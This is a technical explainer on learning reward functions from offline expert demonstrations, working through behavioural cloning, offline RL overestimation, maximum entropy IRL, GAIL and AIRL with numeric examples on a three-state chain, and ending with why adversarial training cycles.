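# Learning rewards from offline demonstrations without adversarial training

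## What is a reward function, and why learn one from demonstrations?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well on it. In chess the rule is short (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can do both, and can record themselves doing both. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from behaviour like this, assuming that the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

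In the offline form of the problem, the algorithm has only the recordings. It cannot try an action to see what happens or get more information from the expert.

### The vocabulary, on a chain of three states

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},T,d_0,r,\gamma).$$

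Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A simple example is a chain of three states, A, B and C. The action *right* moves the agent one state along, or leaves it in C if it is already there. The action *left* moves it one state back, or leaves it in A. Each step taken from C gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The agent starts in A, the discount factor is 0.9, and the expert always moves right.

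A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; for this expert, $\pi_E(\text{right}\mid s)=1$ everywhere. The return is the total reward along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The expert reaches C after two steps, so its return is $0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=8.1$. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. The Q-function answers the same question for an agent that first takes some particular action and only then follows the policy:

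$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G\mid s_0=s\,],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a\,].$$

Nobody has to add up infinite sums to find these numbers, because each value depends on the next one in a simple way. That relation is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For the optimal policy, the expectation over the next action becomes a maximum, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

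Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a procedure. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm moves its current estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward it saw plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right].$$

If every estimate in the chain starts at zero and $\alpha=0.5$, one step in C raises $V(C)$ to 0.5. A later step from B to C then raises $V(B)$ to 0.225, although B itself gives no reward. Information about the reward spreads backwards one link at a time, and errors in the estimates spread the same way.

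The last definition is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a)+\gamma\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a)+\dots$$

The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. The occupancies depend on behaviour, and the rewards depend on the task. A policy with the same occupancies as the expert therefore earns the same return as the expert, whatever the reward is. Here are the numbers for the chain.

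| State | Value under the expert | Q of right | Q of left | Expert's occupancy of right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 0.9 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

### Copying the expert

The simplest use of demonstrations needs no reward. Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the recordings $D$ as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label, and fits the policy that best predicts one from the other:

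$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The clone is trained on states from the expert's behaviour, but at test time the states come from its own. A small error can take it to a state that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the dataset. It has no examples to guide it there, so it is likely to err again, a problem called compounding error. Levine and colleagues give the standard worst case: if the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states and an episode lasts $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can first err, and the other from the number of steps left in which it can keep erring. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$, that is 10 mistakes. If the learner could run its own policy and have the expert label the states it reached,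 the figure would be $H\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in $H$ seen with cloning, even if it can query the expert as it goes. This is consistent with the linear figure, which counts mistakes, because the proof concerns lost reward, and a single mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode if the learner cannot recover. In the standard analysis, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets it out, the loss scales with $H$ times the largest total reward possible in an episode. This becomes quadratic when every step can give a reward, because the largest total then grows with $H$ too.

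For discounted problems, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the clone's loss by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average gap between its action probabilities and the expert's. If a clone on the chain goes left one time in a hundred, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of the expert's 8.1. Solving the Bellman equation gives an actual loss of about 0.1, because a step left always lands in a state where the clone has seen what to do. The bounds describe the worst case, so the loss in a particular environment may be far smaller. It may also be larger than a quadratic bound suggests. In continuous control, the setting of most robotics, errors can compound exponentially in the horizon, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

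### Learning from a fixed dataset with rewards

Offline reinforcement learning also works from recordings, but these include rewards, and the aim is to do better than whoever produced them. This is useful in medicine, for example, because, as Levine and colleagues point out, hospitals have many treatment histories but cannot test a half-trained policy on patients.

To improve on the data, the algorithm has to judge actions that the data do not contain, and standard methods do this badly. Q-learning, the best-known TD method for finding an optimal policy, uses the update

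$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Rawat and Rust note that its proof of convergence needs the learner to sample every state-action pair infinitely often. The chain's expert never goes left. Suppose a neural network, with no data on going left from B, gives that action a value of 20 when the correct figure is 7.29. The maximum over actions in B is then 20, so the target for moving right from A becomes $0.9\times20=18$ instead of 8.1, even though the data cover that move well. The resulting policy goes left in B for a payoff that does not exist.

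An online learner would go left, land in A, receive no reward and lower its estimate, and a few more trips would remove the error. An offline learner keeps the error because no transition in the dataset updates the mistaken value. Such overestimates are to be expected, since taking the maximum over many uncertain estimates tends to select one that is too high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes the problem to this same term of the update, and reports that the stabilising tricks of online learning reduce the overestimation only slightly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that estimates are least certain for unfamiliar actions, and that repeated TD updates accumulate the errors. The usual remedies keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or deliberately lower values where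 there is little supporting data, which is called conservatism.

### The problem Ng and Russell posed

Cloning needs no rewards but can only imitate the expert's actions. Offline reinforcement learning can also make use of unseen actions, but it needs rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would supply the rewards missing from the dataset. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the now common formulation, in which the task is to take a Markov decision process without its reward, and either the expert's policy or a set of its trajectories, and find the reward that best explains that policy or those trajectories.

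For a finite MDP with rewards on states, "explains" has an exact meaning. If the expert's action is $a_1$ in every state, Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$P_{a_1}V\ \ge\ P_a V,\qquad\text{where } V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V.$$

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the result. $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $R$ is the list of state rewards, and $V$ is the list of state values under the expert. The inequality must hold in every state, so the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative would lead to. On the chain, this condition reduces to two inequalities, $R_C\ge R_B$ and $R_A\le 0.1R_B+0.9R_C$. The true reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies both, and so do many others, including a reward of zero everywhere.

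The formula includes the transition probabilities $P_a$ even for actions the expert never takes. Ng and Russell could assume these were known, but someone who has only a recording of the expert moving right has no evidence of what moving *left* would do.

### What a reward is good for

The main argument for learning a reward despite these obstacles, rather than settling for the clone, is that a reward transfers better when the environment changes. The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If we rewire the chain so that *left* leads towards C, the clone keeps pressing right and never leaves A. But a reward for being in C still describes the task, and an algorithm that plans with it will switch to pressing left. Arora and Doshi make the same point about noisier transitions, which can make a copied policy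 useless without changing the reward.

This works only with the right reward. A reward for pressing *right* explains the original expert just as well, but fails after the rewiring as the clone does. Rawat and Rust recount a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs at test time. The agent failed completely when trained with a method that mixed the original dynamics into the reward. With a method designed to separate the two, the ant learned a new, crawling gait. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say only that a reward can transfer "in principle", because demonstrations under one set of dynamics determine only part of the reward, and transfer is safe only to environments that depend on that part.

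Some researchers want the reward itself because it describes what the expert is trying to achieve. Ng and Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, and economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices before IRL had a name. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that its history held little evidence about lower rates. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax. They could then compute how drivers would behave under other taxes, which a summary of past behaviour would not have allowed.

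A reward also lets an algorithm train beyond the demonstrations, because it can score situations that no expert recorded. Arora and Doshi cite the case that made IRL well known, in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning with the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. At the largest scale so far, a Google Maps project fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

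### What "offline" rules out, and two kinds of dataset

*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) defines a strict version of the offline problem. The learner has a limited set of expert trajectories, made up of states and actions. It has no rewards, does not know the transition rule, and cannot ask the expert for feedback. This rules out expert labelling, which reduces compounding error, and requesting demonstrations under other dynamics, which Villin and colleagues propose as a remedy for poor transfer. It also rules out the usual way of doing IRL, an adversarial loop that repeatedly runs the learner's latest policy in the environment to compare it with the expert.

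It also weakens the case for learning a reward. Transfer and training beyond the demonstrations both need additional experience, from a simulator, a new environment or more data. If the policy trains on the same few trajectories as the reward, there are fewer reasons to prefer a learned reward to plain cloning. Azad and colleagues argue that TD learning on a reward accounts for the longer-term consequences of actions, which cloning ignores.

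How much this matters depends on the dataset, and "offline" covers two kinds. In the demonstrations-only setting, which *SR-Reward* uses, every transition comes from the expert. In the mixed-data setting, the learner has some expert demonstrations and a larger pool of transitions, without rewards, from policies of varying or unknown quality.

On the chain, the demonstrations contain only three transitions: A to B, B to C, and C to itself, all by moving right. A mixed dataset might add a step left from B to A, which shows what *left* does. With a learned reward for that step, TD learning can compute the move's value ($0.9\times8.1=7.29$, if the reward is right) instead of guessing it. A larger dataset can also contain pieces of behaviour worth recombining. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to cook a soup with onions and carrots from records of one soup with onions and meat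 and another with carrots and cucumbers.

The learned reward matters more with a mixed pool, however, because it has to rank states and actions the expert never chose. Errors in the reward can lead a policy trained on the pool to states that a cloned policy would never reach. With demonstrations alone, a policy that stays near the data may score well under almost any learned reward. So if a policy trained on the learned reward does as well as one trained on the true reward, that is weaker evidence for the learned reward on expert data than on a mixed pool.

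## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward?

Ng and Russell's inequalities allow many rewards that explain an expert's behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, so an algorithm needs another way to choose among them. The methods that shaped the field, published between 2004 and 2017, take a candidate reward, work out how a learner pursuing it would behave, and change the reward until the learner behaves like the expert.

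### Matching features

A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane, but few drivers could state the exact proportions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, and that only the weights $w$ are unknown. They define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

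$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the expected return is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under every choice of weights. Near-matches are almost as good. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then

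$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

If the reward is linear in the features, a learner can therefore do as well as the expert even if nobody has identified the reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a learner as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
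3. Stop if that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise run reinforcement learning with those weights as the reward, add the resulting policy to the list, and go back to step 2.

On the three-state chain, suppose each state has one feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The expert's feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 8.1), and those of a first policy that always goes left are (10, 0, 0). The weights that separate the two by the widest margin point along their difference, and are about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy for these weights always goes right, so it matches the expert and the algorithm stops.

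The true reward was (0, 0, 1), but the algorithm has found a different one, with a heavy penalty for being in A. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method need not recover the true reward, and they guarantee only its performance. With $k$ features, $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability $1-\delta$. For three features, a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2,900 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure. The chain has no randomness, so one long demonstration would be enough there.

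### Choosing the least committed explanation

Feature matching usually has many solutions. Suppose a driver can take route X or Y, which each last 10 minutes, or route Z, which lasts 20, and the recorded trips average 12 minutes. The driver must take Z on 20% of trips, but any split of the other 80% between X and Y fits the average. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the features require. Here it gives 40% to X, 40% to Y and 20% to Z.

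The general solution comes from a standard constrained optimisation. Let $P(\zeta)$ be the probability of a path $\zeta$, let $f_\zeta$ be its total feature counts, and let $\tilde f$ be the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ while keeping $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$. With a multiplier $\theta$ on the feature constraint and $\eta$ on the total, setting the derivative to zero gives $-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\eta=0$. Hence

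$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta}e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}.$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. The total reward of a path is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ times as likely. In the driving example, Z takes 10 minutes longer than X and is half as likely, so the weight is $-\ln 2/10$, or about −0.07 per minute.

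To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is $L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own expected feature count, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta .$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the expert encounters a feature more often than the learner does, that feature's weight goes up, and the learner, which follows the new reward, encounters it more often in the next round. The gradient reaches zero when the counts match, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

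The smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose the expert picks action 1 80% of the time, and the only feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. At $\theta=0$ the learner picks each action half the time, so the gradient is $0.8-0.5=0.3$. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.3, which raises the learner's probability of action 1 to 0.57 and reduces the gradient to 0.23. Learning converges when $e^\theta/(e^\theta+1)=0.8$, at $\theta=\ln 4\approx1.39$. Only the difference between the rewards matters here, so rewards of 11.39 and 10 would produce the same behaviour as 1.39 and 0.

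If the expert picked action 1 every time, the gradient would stay positive for every finite $\theta$, and the reward would grow without limit. The expert on the chain, who never goes left, creates the same problem. Practical methods therefore need to keep the reward from growing too large.

They also need the learner's feature counts at every step, and large problems have too many possible paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues compute the counts with two sweeps, both of which use the transition probabilities. A backward sweep from the end of the horizon adds up the exponentiated rewards available from each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward sweep then applies those action probabilities, beginning with the starting distribution, to find how often the learner visits each state.

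For a road map, these are known. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They fitted weights for 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The overlap was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method based on margins.

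### Soft values and random environments

When transitions are random, a path's probability depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 method handles this with an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 thesis replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The agent then maximises reward plus an entropy bonus at each step, and its optimal policy has a simple form, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives from a "soft" version of the Bellman equation:

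$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The log-sum replaces the usual maximum over actions. In the one-decision example, with rewards $\ln4$ and 0, the soft value is $\ln(4+1)=\ln 5$, and the two actions have probabilities 4/5 and 1/5. In a related model from economics, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang also proves that this model leads to the same equations when the shocks have a particular distribution.

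Soft values also fix a distortion that Ziebart and colleagues found in models that choose actions by ordinary Q-values. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model based on ordinary Q-values gives that turn a probability of 1/2, so its two routes get 1/4 each while the third gets 1/2. The soft value of the shared turn is $\ln 2$ higher than that of the third route because the turn leads to two routes, so the turn gets a probability of 2/3 and each route gets 1/3.

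None of this requires a linear reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) differentiates the soft value step by step for an arbitrary reward $r_\theta$, such as a neural network. The calculation leads to the same kind of gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

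Each update raises the reward for states the expert visits and lowers it for states the learner visits, and the learner then changes its behavior to earn more reward. Adversarial methods later used the same loop with a trained discriminator.

### The min-max objective

The same contest can be written as a single optimisation problem. In the notation of Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, adapted to unnormalised occupancy measures, it is

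$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \ \alpha H(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\left(\rho^\pi(s,a)-\rho^{E}(s,a)\right)r(s,a)+\psi(r).$$

The inner maximisation trains a learner on the current reward, with an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ of weight $\alpha$. The outer minimisation finds a reward that gives the best learner as little advantage over the expert as possible. The regulariser $\psi$ penalises rewards to keep them within bounds or to favour some over others.

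According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), this min-max problem is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the expert's true distribution is known, and also for finite data if transitions are deterministic. With random transitions and finite data, the two are no longer equivalent, and only the min-max problem is guaranteed to be convex. For linear rewards, the paper proves that the KL divergence between trajectory distributions, relative to the best reward in the class, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations. Earlier results for IRL gave only $1/\sqrt n$.

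Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed what the regulariser does to the learner. The objective is convex in the reward and concave in the occupancy measure, so the minimum and maximum can swap places. For a fixed policy, the inner problem is then to find the reward that best exposes the difference between expert and learner, after paying the penalty:

$$\psi^*(\rho^E-\rho^\pi)=\max_r\ \sum_{s,a}\left(\rho^E(s,a)-\rho^\pi(s,a)\right)r(s,a)-\psi(r).$$

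The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. The policy now maximises $\alpha H(\pi)-\psi^*(\rho^E-\rho^\pi)$, which does not contain the reward. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning finds a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, for instance, the reward that best separates the expert from the learner is 1 wherever the expert goes more often and −1 wherever the learner does. The gap between their expected rewards is then the sum of the absolute differences in occupancy. The table below gives this and other cases, with values for the one-decision example when the learner still picks each action half the time.

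| Restriction or penalty on the reward | Resulting measure of mismatch | Value for 80% against 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Zero for an exact match, otherwise infinite | Infinite |
| Linear in features, weights of length at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations | 0.30 |
| Every reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation) | 0.60 |
| Squared reward, averaged over the expert's visits | A quarter of the chi-squared divergence | 0.14 |
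| Ho and Ermon's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | 0.10 |

Feature matching is the linear case. It fails if no linear combination of the features explains the expert well, and on a simulated four-legged robot Ho and Ermon found that it did worse than choosing actions at random. Without a regulariser, the learner must match the demonstrations exactly. A finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, so the learner could never visit those pairs.

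### GAIL

Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any positive reward function and leads to an algorithm they named generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which makes no difference to the method.) The objective is

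$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The algorithm starts from the expert's trajectories, an initial policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the learner's.
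3. Treat $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward and take one policy step. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move at once.

Earlier methods solved a whole reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, whereas GAIL takes only one policy step. It needs no transition probabilities because it samples from the environment. On nine simulated control tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a robot arm to a target. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still introduces GAIL as a solution to an IRL problem followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

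### The discriminator at equilibrium

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator has a closed form. At each state-action pair it maximises $\rho^E\log D+\rho^\pi\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^E(s,a)+\rho^\pi(s,a)}.$$

Here are its values in the one-decision example, where the expert picks action 1 in 80% of cases, along with the rewards GAIL would assign.

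| Learner's probability of action 1 | $D$ for action 1 | $D$ for action 2 | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The expert behaves the same way in all three rows, but the action with the higher reward changes from 1 to 2. GAIL's reward measures how the learner currently differs from the expert, so it is useful for training the learner but is weak evidence of what the expert prefers.

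When the learner matches the expert, $\rho^\pi=\rho^E$ and the discriminator outputs one half for every pair they visit, which makes the reward for each of those pairs $\ln2\approx0.69$. On the chain, neither the expert nor the matched learner ever goes left, so the formula for that action gives 0/0 and a neural network could output anything. If it output one half there too, the reward would be the same everywhere, and a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent that moved back and forth between A and B would then collect the same 6.9 as one that went straight to C.

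The reward goes flat because of the penalty. In terms of the reward $r$, the penalty for each expert pair is $r-\log(1-e^{-r})$, which is lowest at $r=\ln2$. Once the occupancies match, the difference term in the min-max objective is zero for every reward, so the penalty alone determines the reward. Maximum entropy IRL also ends with matching occupancies but keeps a reward gap of $\ln 4$, because without a reward its learner would drift back towards random behaviour.

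GAIL's optional entropy bonus has the same effect, but the effect is tiny. In the one-decision example, a bonus of weight $\lambda$ leaves a reward gap of $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of the learner's two action probabilities. Ho and Ermon used a bonus only on the robot-arm task, where a weight of 0.001 helped. In the one-decision example, that weight would leave a gap of about 0.0014, which a trained network's errors could easily exceed.

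### AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the adversarial training but built a reward into the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, uses the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ goes into the formula directly, and the algorithm learns only the score $f$. The reward for the policy is the log-odds of the discriminator, which simplify:

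$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is an entropy bonus, so the learner is doing maximum entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as its reward. At equilibrium $D$ is again one half everywhere, so its output is useless as a reward. But this now requires $e^f=\pi_E(a\mid s)$, or $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ is still usable as a reward. In the one-decision example, $f$ is $\ln0.8$ for action 1 and $\ln0.2$ for action 2, a gap of $\ln4$, the same as in maximum entropy IRL.

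This score is still not the true reward. By the soft Bellman equation, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the advantage, or how much better or worse an action is than the state's overall value. Leaving out entropy for simplicity, the advantages on the chain are 0 for every move right, and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for moving left from A, B and C. Used as a reward, these values penalise moving left but don't show that C is the goal. As Kang points out, such a reward contains only the expert's action probabilities, which could also be learned by fitting the demonstrations directly.

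To separate the goal from the advantage, Fu and colleagues split the score in two:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The reward term is $g$, and the rest is potential shaping. Along a run, the shaping terms cancel in pairs, leaving $-h(s_0)$ whatever the agent does after the start, so they cannot change which policy is best. On the chain, setting $g$ to the true reward, $(0,0,1)$, and $h$ to the value function, $(8.1,\,9,\,10)$, reproduces all six advantages. For example, moving left from B gives $0+0.9\times8.1-9=-1.71$.

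For this to work, the reward term $g$ has to depend only on the state. If $g$ could also depend on the action, it could absorb the whole advantage and leave $h$ at zero. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, only under further conditions, including deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state.

The training procedure resembles GAIL's.

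1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its transitions.
2. Train $g$ and $h$ together, by logistic regression, so that $D$ separates the expert's transitions from the learner's.
3. Compute the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ for the learner's transitions.
4. Update the policy on that reward with any policy optimisation method, and return to step 1.

After training, $g$ is the learned reward, and a new policy can train on it without the discriminator.

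In 2016, Finn and colleagues proposed putting the policy's probability into the discriminator, and applied the idea to whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented that version, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks, which they attribute to the high variance of judging entire trajectories. AIRL judges single transitions instead. With 50 demonstrations per task and a reward term that could depend on actions, it did about as well as GAIL. On a simulated four-legged ant, AIRL scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the experts 1,538. On a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840, GAIL 1,643 and the experts 1,811.

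AIRL's score on HalfCheetah fell to 892 with the state-only reward term. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this trade-off as a weakness of AIRL, because the version that imitates best is not the one whose reward carries over to a changed environment.

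## Why is the adversarial loop unstable and costly?

GAIL and AIRL train a policy and a discriminator against each other. Scores often swing up and down during training, some runs never match the expert, and a single run can take millions of simulator steps. Five separate problems contribute to this, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

### Circling the equilibrium

The first problem already appears in a game with two numbers. One player picks $x$ to make the payoff $xy$ small, and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

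$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$, because the cross terms cancel. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}\approx1.005$ per step and about 1.64 over 100 steps. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) points out that the distance grows at any positive learning rate. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) reports that the outward spiral can occur even if the step size shrinks towards zero.

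Imitation has the same structure. In the one-decision example, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8 and the learner picks it with probability $p$. If action 1 has reward $r$ and action 2 has reward zero, the learner's advantage over the expert is $(p-0.8)\,r$. This is the $xy$ game with the equilibrium moved to $p=0.8$. Starting from $p=0.5$ and $r=0$ with steps of 0.1, the learner reaches $p=0.8$ after 16 steps. By then the reward has risen to 0.32, so $p$ keeps increasing and reaches 1 by step 23. The reward then falls, $p$ drops back to about 0.57, and the learner keeps cycling between those extremes.

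Maximum entropy IRL converged to the correct solution on this problem because it fully optimized the policy for each new reward, and the entropy bonus made the policy change smoothly with the reward. GAIL takes only one policy step per reward, which saves computation but allows training to cycle.

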